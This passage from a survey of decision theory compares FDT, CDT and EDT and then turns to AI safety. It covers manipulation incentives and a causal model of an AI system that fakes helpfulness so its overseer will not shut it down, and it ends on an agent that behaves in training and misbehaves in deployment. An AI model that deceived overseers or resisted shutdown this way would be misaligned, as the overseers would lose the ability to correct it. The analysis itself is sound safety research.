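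Transparent Newcomb violates the first condition, because the chance of seeing a full box is 99% under one rule and 1% under the other. Counterfactual mugging violates the second. The *Timeline of decision theory* credits this problem to Vladimir Nesov, who posted it in March 2009. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth

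50% × $10,000 − 50% × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Yet an agent that has seen tails knows that paying will cost it $100 and bring it nothing.

CDT and EDT agents refuse at that point, although they would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency and treats it as a safety problem, because an AI system that expects to disagree with its later self has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

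Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual mugging is a fair test of an agent. According to Arbital, a problem is fair under updateless theories if the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input, including inputs it never receives. Under an updateful version of timeless decision theory, a problem is fair only if the payoff depends on what the agent does given the inputs it actually receives, so counterfactual mugging is fair only by the updateless standard.

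### What to forget

An agent could also forget some of its observations and keep others. In *Operationalizing FDT*, which Vivek Hebbar posted in March 2026, this option follows from a detail in the definition of an intervention. The example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. He predicts well. Rescue is worth 1,000 to her, and paying costs her 1.

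In a logical-causal graph, the node "my algorithm pays" has arrows to both the rescue and the payment. When the traveller has to pay, she is already in town, so she has observed the rescue, which is an effect of the node she is about to set. This can't happen in a physical causal graph, because an act's effects come after it. Pearl's intervention therefore never needed a rule for handling such observations.

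If the traveller keeps the observation, she is in town whatever she decides. Paying gives her 999 and refusing gives her 1,000, so she refuses. If she forgets it, paying gives her 999 and refusing leaves her in the desert with 0, so she pays.

Hebbar's second choice is whether to cut the links into the node, as Pearl's intervention does. This choice matters in logical XOR blackmail, where an agent finds a proof early in its life that it will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money does not affect whether it dies. If the agent leaves the incoming links in place, burning the money is excellent evidence that it will live, so it burns it. If it cuts them, its chance of dying is the same whether or not it burns the money, so it keeps the $10.

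| | Keep observations of downstream nodes | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut incoming links** | refuses the driver, keeps the $10 | pays the driver, keeps the $10 |
| **Leave incoming links** | refuses the driver, burns the $10 (this is EDT) | pays the driver, burns the $10 |

Whether the counterfactual forgets what the agent has observed determines the result in the hitchhiker case, and whether it cuts determines the result in the blackmail case, so the two choices are independent. Hebbar's working version of FDT does both, though Hebbar is unsure that cutting is right. To keep the $10, the agent has to expect to die soon and also believe that burning the money would not have saved it. That belief is odd, because the agent has a proof that burning the money and dying soon never occur together.

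Hebbar also doubts that an agent could end up in this position. In the usual version of XOR blackmail, a trustworthy predictor sends a message containing the claim, and the agent updates on it. Hebbar's agent never updates on observations, so it is hard to see how it could prove the claim unless burning the money really had some logical connection to dying.

The ban on updating has a separate motivation, which is a betting error. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, a fair coin determines whether a sleeper wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), and she never remembers an earlier waking. On one common view, she should put the probability of tails at 2/3 whenever she wakes. Suppose that each time she can accept a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. An EDT or FDT agent reasons that she will choose the same way at both wakings, so tails would bring $2:

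2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = +$0.33

She accepts, and over many repetitions she loses an average of 50% × $3 − 50% × $2 = $0.50 per experiment. She has counted the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. If she leaves the probability of tails at 50%, the error disappears. Hebbar adopts this fix somewhat reluctantly and considers the need for it a drawback of both theories.

Forgetting only the nodes downstream of its choice would not make an agent pay in counterfactual mugging, because the coin isn't one of them. A general ban on updating would make it pay. But if the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin, and the agent works out the digit itself, then under Hebbar's version the agent refuses again unless it is also willing to ignore some of its own mathematics. Anyone who wants an agent to reason from its prior beliefs therefore has to specify how early those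 beliefs are and whether they include arithmetic.

### Better on average, worse here

The main argument for updatelessness is that it earns agents more. MacDermott and colleagues point out that CDT and EDT agents, if offered a contract before the prediction, would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000 whenever box B is full, because this raises their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. An agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act has the same expected winnings without a contract. Yudkowsky and Soares see FDT agents' ability to adopt the best predisposition on the spot as an advantage of the theory.

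In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends CDT here in the usual way, arguing that anyone who can see what is in the boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both, even if people who reason this way do poorly on average.

Ignoring an observation has much worse consequences in MacAskill's Bomb case. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the case with two transparent boxes, Left and Right. The agent can see a live bomb in Left. The predictor put it there because she predicted that the agent would choose Right on seeing it, and her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction. In MacAskill's version, choosing Right costs $100.

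A policy of choosing Right costs $100 every time, while a policy of choosing Left is fatal once in 10²⁴ times. Left is the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶, so FDT recommends it even when the agent can see the bomb.

Defenders of FDT can reply that almost no one who follows its advice will ever see the bomb. That is true, but the case is about the rare agent who does. This agent knows it is not in the other situations that FDT averages over, and no later encounter will make up for its sacrifice.

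One exchange in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* is about whether average results can support a decision theory. The critic imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. The reply, much like Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the alphabetical rule, is that only fair problems count, and that FDT wins on those, including Parfit's hitchhiker. This answers the torture example but does not settle the Bomb case, which is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard because the predictor responds to what the agent would do rather than to its theory.

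The two sides agree on every number here but are evaluating different things. A designer who must choose a system's policy before it observes anything should compare averages, and the case for $990,010 over $11,000 is overwhelming. It doesn't follow that an agent facing the bomb has any reason of its own to choose Left. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts this and proposes to treat the updateless verdicts as cooperation with one's past self, separate from the theory of which act is best now. This keeps the recommendations the same and makes them easier to accept. But an agent that never made a promise could still ask why it should keep one, and the designer would need to build in an answer.

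### Changing the past instead of cutting links

Pearl's procedure keeps the background conditions and replaces an equation, while backtracking counterfactuals keep the equations and change the background conditions. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) gives the example of a factory where one stop signal controls two production lines. The signal is on and both lines have stopped. If line A had kept running, would line B have kept running? Under an intervention on line A, the signal stays on and line B stays stopped. Under backtracking, line A could have kept running only if the signal had been off, so line B would have run as well.

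A backtracking counterfactual often has more than one answer. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' model, Y could have been 3 because ε₂ was 2, and Z would then have been 3, as under the intervention. Y could also have been 3 because X was 2, giving Z = 4, or because X and ε₂ were both 1.5, giving Z = 3.5. To choose among these, the modeller has to supply a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds given the actual one, usually favouring those close to it. In *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), whether backtracking is allowed likewise depends on the choice of which alternative states count as closest.

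The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the factory, with the twins' source code in place of the stop signal. If one twin had acted differently under unchanged laws, the code must have been different, so the other twin would have acted differently too. An agent that evaluates its options by backtracking therefore cooperates, and it needs only physical arrows to reach that choice. It also never considers the impossible rows of the best-of-3 problem, because no background condition makes one copy press the button while its identical copies do nothing.

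However, the same agent doesn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem, since under unchanged laws it would have smoked only if it had the lesion. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that backtracking gives the same answers for any two models whose equations have the same solutions, even if their arrows differ. For example, if X and Y always match, the answers are the same whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. An agent that relies on backtracking alone thus can't distinguish a predictor from a lesion, as FDT's graph is meant to do.

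Backtracking helps with the question of observations because it makes keeping them a matter of degree. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention an extreme option in which the alternative background is independent of the actual one, so what really happened doesn't affect the answer. If an agent facing a full box uses this option to calculate what it would have received under each rule, it finds $990,010 for "one box" and $11,000 for "both", which are the updateless figures. They also describe a scheme by the psychologists Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp, in which each background condition keeps its actual value with probability s and otherwise takes a fresh random value. For a two-boxer looking at a full box, s = 1 gives the same result as abduction followed by setting R, and s = 0 gives the updateless result. The preferred rule changes from "both" to "one box" once s falls below about 0.49.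 The model provides no reason to prefer one value of s to another.

de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, let the modeller specify which background conditions may change and hold the others at their actual values. If the restriction is too tight, the supposition can become impossible. Take the same two-boxer and ask what would have happened if it had taken one box, allowing its rule to change but not the predictor's error. With a different rule, the error would have left box B empty, and the agent would have taken both boxes anyway. The question has no answer until the error may change as well. The box is then full, and the agent receives $1,000,000.

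De Aguas and Jullum associate backtracking with diagnosis and intervention with action. People seem to make a similar distinction in ordinary usage. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. A person deciding what to do usually wants to know about effects, which favours intervening.

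But intervening also has a problem if the world is deterministic. The laws and the initial conditions together imply what the agent will do, so if it had done something else, either a law would have failed or the distant past would have been different. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that the initial conditions were not what they were. If it backtracks, it must conclude that it would win by accepting, since accepting would require a different past. If it instead allows a small violation of the laws, it should accept a bet that the laws are false. Accepting either bet looks absurd to anyone confident about the laws and the past.

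The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tries to avoid both conclusions with causal models that let one say that the laws would have held, and that the past would have been the same, but not the two claims together. Schwarz objects, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, that it would then be rational to accept a bet on the laws and a bet on the past, but the theory would not settle whether to accept a single bet that combines them.

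## Whether logical dependence can be learned or tested

An agent needs a graph to compute counterfactuals, whatever method it uses. Researchers who use causal models can usually describe an experiment that could show that an arrow in the graph is wrong. Their strongest complaint about logical decision theory is that nobody can describe such an experiment for the arrows that FDT adds.

### What an experiment can set

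MacDermott and colleagues consider how an agent could estimate the expected utilities that each theory compares.

| Theory | How to estimate them |
|---|---|
| EDT | watch similar agents in the same situation |
| CDT | assign acts to such agents at random |
| Updateless EDT | watch agents that follow different rules |
| Updateless CDT | assign rules to agents at random |
| FDT | no known method |

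In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter could toss a coin after the predictor has filled the boxes to decide whether each participant takes one box or both. Those assigned both boxes would average $1,000 more than those assigned one. If she instead installed a randomly chosen rule in each of a group of robots before the predictor inspected them, the one-boxers would average far more than the two-boxers.

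In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter can reprogram one twin, but the other will carry on as before. Reprogramming both would produce the outcomes FDT predicts, but only because she decided in advance which machines to change, and the arrows of a logical-causal graph are supposed to show her that. She also wouldn't have changed what the original algorithm returns, just as rewiring calculators on Mars and Venus wouldn't change the product of 123 and 456. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem" and can't say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know.

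Causal models have a milder version of the same problem. A randomised trial works only if no predictor could foresee the assignment, so it measures the effects of unpredicted acts, but an agent in Newcomb's problem wants to evaluate an act that was predicted. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* adds that an agent's choice may not be an intervention in the technical sense. If the causes already in the graph fully determine the choice, nothing is left to serve as an intervention. Random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles would qualify if they sometimes moved its arm, even though the agent can't control them.

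Even when interventions are available, conditioning on them can mislead. Schwarz develops an example of Reuben Stern's in which an agent is split evenly between two hypotheses. Under one, an intervention that makes the agent smoke has a 90% chance, and so, independently, does a good outcome. Under the other, each has a 10% chance. Smoking has no effect on the outcome under either hypothesis. But learning of the intervention raises the agent's confidence in the first hypothesis from 50% to 90%, and its estimate of the chance of a good outcome from 50% to

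90% × 90% + 10% × 10% = 82%

so it would smoke because of a spurious correlation. The remedy is to evaluate the act under each hypothesis separately and then average the results with the original weights of 50%. These difficulties concern how an agent should use experimental results. For logical dependence, it has no such results to use.

### Inferring arrows from independence

When researchers can't run experiments, they often infer a causal graph from patterns of independence in their data. Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* proposes doing the same with mathematical facts, some of which seem to explain others. For example, a power of 3 and a power of 5 differ by 2 in exactly two cases: 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. Intuitively, facts such as 25 + 2 = 27 explain why there are two cases, not the other way round. An agent that hasn't worked out all of mathematics can assign probabilities to such facts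 and check which are independent given which others.

A correlation between two facts isn't enough to determine which way the arrow between them points, but adding a third fact can be. Suppose a predictor's program runs the agent's algorithm and reports the result, or the opposite result if a certain distant digit of π is 7. The agent has worked out neither the digit nor its own output, and thinks it is 70% likely to take one box. Learning the digit would not change that estimate, but it would change the probability that the prediction is "one box", which is 70% if the digit isn't 7 and 30% if it is. If there are no hidden common causes, only one graph matches this pattern exactly, with arrows from the output and the digit to the prediction. If the arrow ran from the prediction to the output instead, the digit could be independent of the output only if it were also independent of the prediction,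 which it isn't.

This example supports Hebbar's answer to the objection that several graphs can imply the same independences. Hebbar expects real situations to contain enough related facts for some pattern among them to determine the direction of dependence.

The method is fragile, though. If the agent thinks it is 50% likely to take one box, the prediction is also 50% likely to be "one box" whatever the digit is. The digit is then independent of both the output and the prediction, so nothing in the agent's beliefs distinguishes cause from effect. If the agent has worked everything out, each probability is 0 or 1, so there are no correlations to examine.

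Hebbar therefore wants a way to restore an agent's earlier ignorance. One candidate is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it runs. We could rewind it to a step before it had settled the relevant facts and read the dependences from its probabilities at that step. But if we rewind too far, those probabilities won't yet reflect that the predictor's program contains the agent's algorithm, and if we don't rewind far enough, the inductor will already have settled the answers.

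Garrabrant, who helped invent logical inductors, considered using them in this way. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), he writes that doing so with Pearl's methods now seems "doomed to fail" because so many of the variables determine one another.

The twins are a case of this, even if a random fault sometimes reverses the twin's act. In FDT's graph, the arrow to the twin's act starts at F, the output of the agent's algorithm, and not at D, the agent's own act. But F and D always have the same value, so once we know one, we learn nothing more about the twin from the other. Patterns of independence therefore can't show whether the arrow starts at F or D. An FDT agent would cooperate in either case, but we can't tell from its beliefs whether the dependence is logical or an ordinary effect of the act.

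Garrabrant also expects the 50% problem to recur. An inductor that has made no progress on two unrelated yes-or-no questions may give each answer a probability of about 50%. Whether the two answers match is then independent of each answer on its own, even though the two together determine it.

### Counting shared steps

Another of Hebbar's proposals needs no artificial ignorance. It adapts a measure that Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, use to look for causal links between single objects, such as two texts. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that prints x, and K(x, y) the length of the shortest program that prints both x and y. The algorithmic mutual information of x and y is

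I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

up to a constant. Hebbar replaces programs with proofs. Two facts depend on each other if the shortest proof of both is shorter than their two separate proofs put together.

Long multiplication gives a small example. Proving that 123 × 456 = 56,088 takes four steps:

1. 123 × 6 = 738
2. 123 × 50 = 6,150
3. 123 × 400 = 49,200
4. 738 + 6,150 + 49,200 = 56,088

Proving that 123 × 457 = 56,211 from scratch also takes four steps. But anyone who has already worked out 123 × 456 can just add 123, so proving both facts takes five steps, and they share 4 + 4 − 5 = 3. Proving both 123 × 456 and 789 × 321 = 253,269 takes eight steps, so those two facts share none.

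The same calculation works for the twins. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps to prove what their algorithm returns and 10 more to prove either twin's act from that. Each act then takes 1,010 steps to prove, and both together take 1,020, so the two proofs share 1,000 steps. If we take the algorithm's output as given, each act takes 10 steps and both take 20, so the proofs share none. We would expect this if the output is a common cause of the two acts, as it is in FDT's graph.

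However, the measure is symmetric. Subtracting 123 from 56,211 to get 56,088 is as easy as adding 123 to go back. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that, because of this symmetry, Janzing and Schölkopf's basic condition identifies only a class of graphs that imply the same independences. The twins' numbers would be the same if the output were a link in a chain from one act to the other. As with the predictor, further facts might narrow the choice. Janzing and Schölkopf also suggest preferring the graph with the simplest mechanisms, but they apply this to probability distributions. It is hard to see what would replace a distribution when one algorithm has one output.

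The switch from programs to proofs matters because the original measure gives the wrong answer for FDT. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who are each told to write down 1,000 binary digits and who both write the digits of π. Identical strings would ordinarily suggest that the two had conferred, but a short program can print these digits, so the strings share too little information to suggest a link. Janzing and Schölkopf want this result because they are looking for a common past. Yudkowsky and Soares want a link here, since their subjunctive dependence is supposed to connect calculators whose makers never met. Counting proof steps provides one, because working out 1,000 digits of π takes many steps even though the program is short.

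A commenter on Hebbar's post objected that a proof of one fact can never make another fact harder to prove, so the measure can't register facts that count against each other. This seems a minor problem, because a machine that always does the opposite of the agent still has to run the agent's algorithm, so the proofs of their two acts share those steps.

A more serious problem is that the count depends on what we treat as a step. If a whole multiplication is one step, 123 × 456 and 123 × 457 share no steps. Shared structure can also be very hard to find. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that an encrypted text has much in common with the original, but cryptographers believe that no efficient test can detect this without the key if the cipher is good enough. It could be just as hard to detect that a predictor is running a scrambled copy of the agent's program.

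Hebbar would still want to check that the resulting graphs match our intuitions about logical causation. For now, the procedure starts with an intuitive guess at the graph and revises it until the dependences fit. Hebbar concedes that a proper theory would leave out the guess.

### Models that allow non-causal dependence

Garrabrant looked for a replacement for graphs because they have trouble with variables that determine one another. His replacement, the finite factored set, is a set of possible worlds written as a product of factors, much as two coordinates specify each point on a grid. Every variable is a function of the factors, and its history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if the first's history is part of the second's.

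Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, restate this theory and explain why graphs fail. For example, a noisy measurement of the average of some exam marks is independent of the marks given the average, and independent of the average given the marks. A graph that represented both facts by d-separation would also imply that the measurement is independent of the marks and the average together, which is false. They replace d-separation with structural independence, which holds when two variables have histories with no factor in common. They prove that this happens exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable.

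For example, suppose we toss two fair coins. The first coin gives no information about whether the two will match, but both coins are in the history of the match, so the histories overlap. The independence is therefore an accident of the odds, and it disappears if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time. (Garrabrant and colleagues bias the first coin instead, which would leave the independence intact.)

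The twins fit into such a model with two factors, F and whether the twin makes an error. F and D then have the same history, and the twin's act comes after both. Garrabrant also defines a type of counterfactual that keeps the actual world but replaces some of its factors with those of another world. Replacing F changes D and the twin's act together, as FDT requires.

But this works because we chose F as a factor. If the algorithm returned "cooperate" only when two lemmas were both true, the lemmas would be the factors, and there would be three ways to make the algorithm return "defect". Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if its value fixes every factor in its history, which rules out this ambiguity. A weaker version requires only that the choice among the alternatives make no difference to what the agent cares about. The main text of *Factored space models* defines no interventions,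 so the later theory improves the account of independence but does not provide FDT's counterfactuals.

Factored sets give a precise account of when an agent can take an observation as given. Garrabrant requires that the agent's choice not affect whether the observed event happens, and that the choice make no difference if the event doesn't happen. These requirements closely match the conditions under which updateless and updateful agents make the same choice.

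*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) keeps Pearl's equations but adds a list of the combinations of values that can occur. Total cholesterol, for instance, is the sum of several kinds. An ordinary causal model lets us set every variable at will, so we could set the total to something other than the sum of its parts. In a model with constraints, that intervention has no solution.

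They also introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation, so that only the constraints and the other equations determine it. Suppose a model records the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the weather fixes it at 35°C, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40°C. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the model has no solution, because the weather still fixes the Celsius variable at 35. Every claim about the result is then trivially true, including that the patient gets heatstroke and that he doesn't. This is much like Schwarz's objection that a false mathematical premise implies everything. If we also disconnect the Celsius variable from the weather, it becomes 40 and the patient gets heatstroke.

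If we add the constraint that the twins' acts match, the model has no solution when we set the agent's act to "defect" while the twin's own equation gives "cooperate". If we also disconnect the twin's act from that equation, the twin defects too, which is FDT's counterfactual. A similar constraint on the best-of-3 problem would exclude the impossible cases that a CDT agent considers.

However, the modeller has to supply the constraint and choose what to disconnect, and that choice can reverse the recommendation. Raising total cholesterol harms the arteries if the increase is in LDL and protects them if it is in HDL. Similarly, if the modeller added the constraint that all smokers and nobody else have the arterial lesion, and disconnected the lesion from its causes, smoking would be the worse choice in the model. Garrabrant and colleagues note that such models have no counterpart to d-separation,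 which makes it harder to learn the constraints from data.

Philosophers have also considered interventions on mathematical facts. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017), Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley discuss cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years, perhaps because a prime number of years helps them avoid predators with shorter cycles. To test whether primeness makes a difference, they suppose that 13 also had the factors 2 and 6. They keep as much of the rest of arithmetic as they can without contradiction and trace the consequences for the insects, which would lose the advantage of a 13-year cycle.

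This is close to what an FDT agent does when it supposes that its algorithm returns a different output. It could produce FDT's counterfactuals if we knew which other mathematical facts to hold fixed. If a second program reaches the same answer by a different method, we could change its output along with the first program's or leave it alone. Either choice leaves most mathematical facts unchanged, and an FDT agent facing that program would need to know which is right.

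### Doing without logical interventions

MacDermott and colleagues' alternative, updateless EDT, avoids the problem by conditioning on R instead of setting it. An agent could estimate how likely a twin is to act as it does by running many pairs of similar programs and counting how often the two act alike.

Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in more cases than one might expect. In logical XOR blackmail, an ordinary EDT agent burns the $10 because doing so is evidence that it will survive. Hebbar suggests that an agent could refuse because, before it found the proof, it would have wanted to commit to refusing. An updateless EDT agent whose prior dates from before the proof would refuse for this reason, without any view about what burning the money causes. Hebbar still has some sympathy for FDT, since a theory should give the right answer for the right reason, and the reason may be that burning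 the money doesn't save the agent's life. But this is only weak support for FDT, because Hebbar is "very uncertain" whether to prefer evidential or logical-causal reasoning.

A more basic objection is that correlations are a poor guide to action. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, has pressed it against defenders of EDT with an example about HAART, a combination of drugs for HIV. Doctors give HAART to the patients who are already very ill, so patients who receive it die more often than those who don't, even though it helps them. With invented numbers for 1,000 patients:

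| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 400 patients, 50% die | 100 patients, 70% die |
| Less ill | 100 patients, 5% die | 400 patients, 10% die |
| All | 500 patients, 41% die | 500 patients, 22% die |

An agent that conditions on treatment compares a death rate of 41% with the drug to 22% without it, and withholds the drug. Yet the drug reduces deaths in both patient groups. If doctors treated everyone, 27.5% would die, and if they treated no one, 40% would.

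Shpitser's own version is harder, because patients can receive the drug twice. Doctors assign the first treatment, A₀, at random. They then record the patient's vital signs, L, and use them to decide on the second treatment, A₁. Nobody records the patient's underlying health, which affects both L and the chance of death. Here the usual correction fails as well. It averages over L at the rates found in the whole study, but the first treatment changes L. If vital signs are good in 80% of patients after a first treatment and in 40% without one, using the overall rate of 60% for everyone ignores part of the drug's benefit. The correct formula uses the rates that follow the chosen first treatment:

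P(death | do(A₀ = a, A₁ = b)) = Σ P(death | A₀ = a, L = l, A₁ = b) × P(L = l | A₀ = a)

where the sum is over the possible values l. To know that this is the right formula, we need the causal graph, since a different graph with the same probabilities could require a different one. Shpitser concludes that EDT can't solve the problem, because its definition mentions only probabilities, and that an agent that uses the graph is really following CDT.

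Defenders of EDT reply that the agent is not one of the doctors in the records. It should condition on "I treat this patient" and on everything else it knows, including that those doctors gave the drug to people who looked ill. An agent that knows nothing about a new patient's health can't be treating the patient for that reason, so its decision is no evidence of illness. It therefore expects a 27.5% chance of death with the drug and 40% without it, the same figures as under an intervention. In the two-stage version, it conditions on the vital signs only for the second decision, because it hasn't seen them when it makes the first. One defender asked what would happen if half the records were about hamsters. Any sensible agent would ignore those records, and ignoring them would not change its decision theory.

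This reply seems right about the drug. An agent can use a causal graph to form its beliefs and still follow EDT, since it would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

But the reply also means that updateless EDT needs the correlation between the agent's *own* rule and the outcome, not just the correlations in someone's data. Records of other agents provide this only if those agents chose for similar reasons, and judging whether they did requires causal knowledge.

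The same difficulty arises when an agent tries to learn about its twin. Suppose two programs give the same answer to 950 of 1,000 test questions. They may reason alike, or they may both tend to pick whichever option comes first. In the second case, the 95% agreement is weak evidence about a decision that one of them makes after long deliberation. An updateless EDT agent has to find out which explanation is right before it relies on the figure. It can do this with ordinary experiments, such as changing the order of the options, without ever supposing that a computation has a different output.

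## Manipulation incentives under different decision theories

A dependence between two copies of a program matters to a designer only if it changes the copies' incentives. Manipulation of users is a good test case because researchers have already proposed several causal methods for removing the incentive to manipulate. Most of these methods cut arrows in the agent's model on paths that start from the agent's act.

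### Influence, incentives and manipulation

A feed influences its readers if they would have held different opinions under another feed, so even a randomly chosen feed influences them. A recommender has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions only if changing them is a means to more clicks. Manipulation requires more than such an incentive. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use the definition "intentional and covert influence" and say that a recommender can meet it by appealing to users' biases and emotions.

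Whether software has intentions is debatable, so *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines intentional influence in terms of incentives. An agent intentionally influences a variable if it has an incentive to control the variable and does influence it. By this standard, the recommender that served angry feeds to strengthen its users' opinions influenced those opinions intentionally.

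"Covert" is harder to define. A commenter on Ward, Everitt and colleagues' post objected that any content could appeal to the biases of the wrong person, so nobody could classify influence as covert without relying on arbitrary social norms. One possible response is to test whether a user would react differently after learning why the system chose a post. If so, the system's influence depended on the user's not knowing. The result would vary from user to user, but an experimenter could at least measure it.

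Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) use a similar comparison to define deception formally in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*. They consider an AI system that is aligned with human preferences with probability 50% and unaligned otherwise. The system knows which it is, but its human overseer doesn't. The system decides whether to help people, and the overseer sees that decision before choosing whether to shut the system down. An aligned system gets 1 for helping and −1 for not helping, and an unaligned one gets the reverse. Either kind gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if it doesn't. The overseer gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or keeping an aligned one on, and −1 for a mistake.

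Suppose the overseer shuts down any system that doesn't help:

| | Helps and stays on | Doesn't help and is off |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned system | 1 + 10 = 11 | −1 − 10 = −11 |
| Unaligned system | −1 + 10 = 9 | 1 − 10 = −9 |

Both kinds help, so the overseer learns nothing from seeing a system help and never shuts one down. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli then apply three tests:

1. The system has an incentive to *influence* the overseer if some worse policy would have led to a different decision, however the overseer best responded to it. If only aligned systems helped, the overseer would shut down half of them, so it has this incentive.
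2. It has an incentive to *signal* its type if the incentive to influence would disappear once the overseer could see the type directly. It would, because the overseer would then ignore what the system did.
3. It has an incentive to *deceive* the overseer if the overseer would also have acted differently after seeing the type. Here the overseer would have shut down every unaligned system.

The test for influence covers more than instrumental control incentives, because the system need not gain from the influence. In another of their examples, an AI system deceives a person as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions. The test also compares whole policies and lets the overseer adapt to each, which is closer to setting the decision rule R than to setting a single act D.

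### Ignoring chosen routes to reward

Farquhar and colleagues start from parts of the world that they call delicate. Rewards for these parts are hard to write, and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, since few people would want a company to rank political beliefs. The market price of an asset is another, because deliberately moving it may be illegal.

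Their remedy is a path-specific objective, which leaves the delicate variable Z out of the agent's reasons for acting. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a default act, d₀.
2. Work out how Z would develop if the agent did d₀.
3. Score each possible act d by the utility it would produce if Z developed in that way while everything else responded to d.

The agent therefore maximises

E[U with Z as it would be under d₀ | do(D = d)]

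This is almost the left-hand side of the test for a control incentive. Farquhar and colleagues train on the nested counterfactual, whereas the test uses it to diagnose an agent. The predicted-clicks objective for recommenders is a special case in which the designer freezes a model of the user's preferences.

In an example of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short way along a river.

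| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, end | reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, end |
| Barge | person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short way and gets 10. If the designer makes the person's position delicate and fixes it at its current value in the agent's calculation, the agent finds that the short way is worth nothing even after barging, so it takes the long way and gets 1. But if the person falls in by accident, the current value is "in the river" and the agent takes the short way, so it still responds to the delicate variable even though it doesn't use it as a means.

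A designer could instead penalise the agent for changing people's preferences. Ward, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with this penalty tries not to influence the user, while an agent with a path-specific objective does not try to influence the user. A drawback of the penalty is that a recommender could reduce it by stopping a user from developing new interests, which a path-specific objective gives it no reason to do.

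The method also gives an agent no reason to avoid side effects. Farquhar and colleagues say that it makes an agent safe only if Z is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs might be stable in this sense. But if the posts that most interest a user would also radicalise them, a recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still do it.

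The objective is also hard to estimate when effects extend over more than one time step. Suppose today's feed affects tomorrow's browsing, which affects both opinions and later clicks. To calculate the objective, a designer has to predict clicks from the browsing that follows the actual feed, but predict opinions from the browsing that would have followed the default feed. No single user can be observed under both feeds at once, so experiments alone can't determine the result. The designer needs a simulator or further assumptions, just as they would to determine whether Ted would have stayed healthy.

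### An agent that treats everyone else as fixed

A path-specific objective requires someone to list the delicate variables. Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, wanted to rule out deception without first having to define it. Their proposal is to rule out something broader, which is any plan that works by affecting another agent's decision. LCDT stands for "lonely CDT", and an LCDT agent decides as follows:

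1. Mark every node in the causal graph that is an agent's decision, including its own later decisions.
2. On every path from the present act D to one of these nodes, cut the last link.
3. Give each node that lost a link the distribution it would have if D followed some fixed prior.
4. Choose the act with the best effects in the graph that remains, as a CDT agent would.

Their iterated-imitation problem shows the effect of the cuts. An agent plays ten rounds against people and tries to match their actions. In each of the first nine rounds, it knows what the person will do, and a match earns 1. A match in the last round earns 20. The last person copies the agent if it failed to match in all nine earlier rounds, and otherwise chooses at random between two actions.

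Match whenever possible: 9 × 1 + 50% × 20 = 19

Fail nine times on purpose: 0 + 20 = 20

CDT and EDT agents both fail on purpose. With n rounds and a final prize of 2n, deliberate failure always earns 1 more than matching (2n rather than 2n − 1). An LCDT agent cuts the links from its early acts to the last person's decision. It calculates that failing in an early round would lose it 1 and gain it nothing, so it matches.

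In another of their problems, the agent can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. Misbehaving in training earns 1 and ends the game. Behaving well in training earns nothing but leads on to deployment, where misbehaving earns 4 and behaving well earns nothing. If the agent misbehaves with probability p wherever it is, it expects

p × 1 + (1 − p) × p × 4

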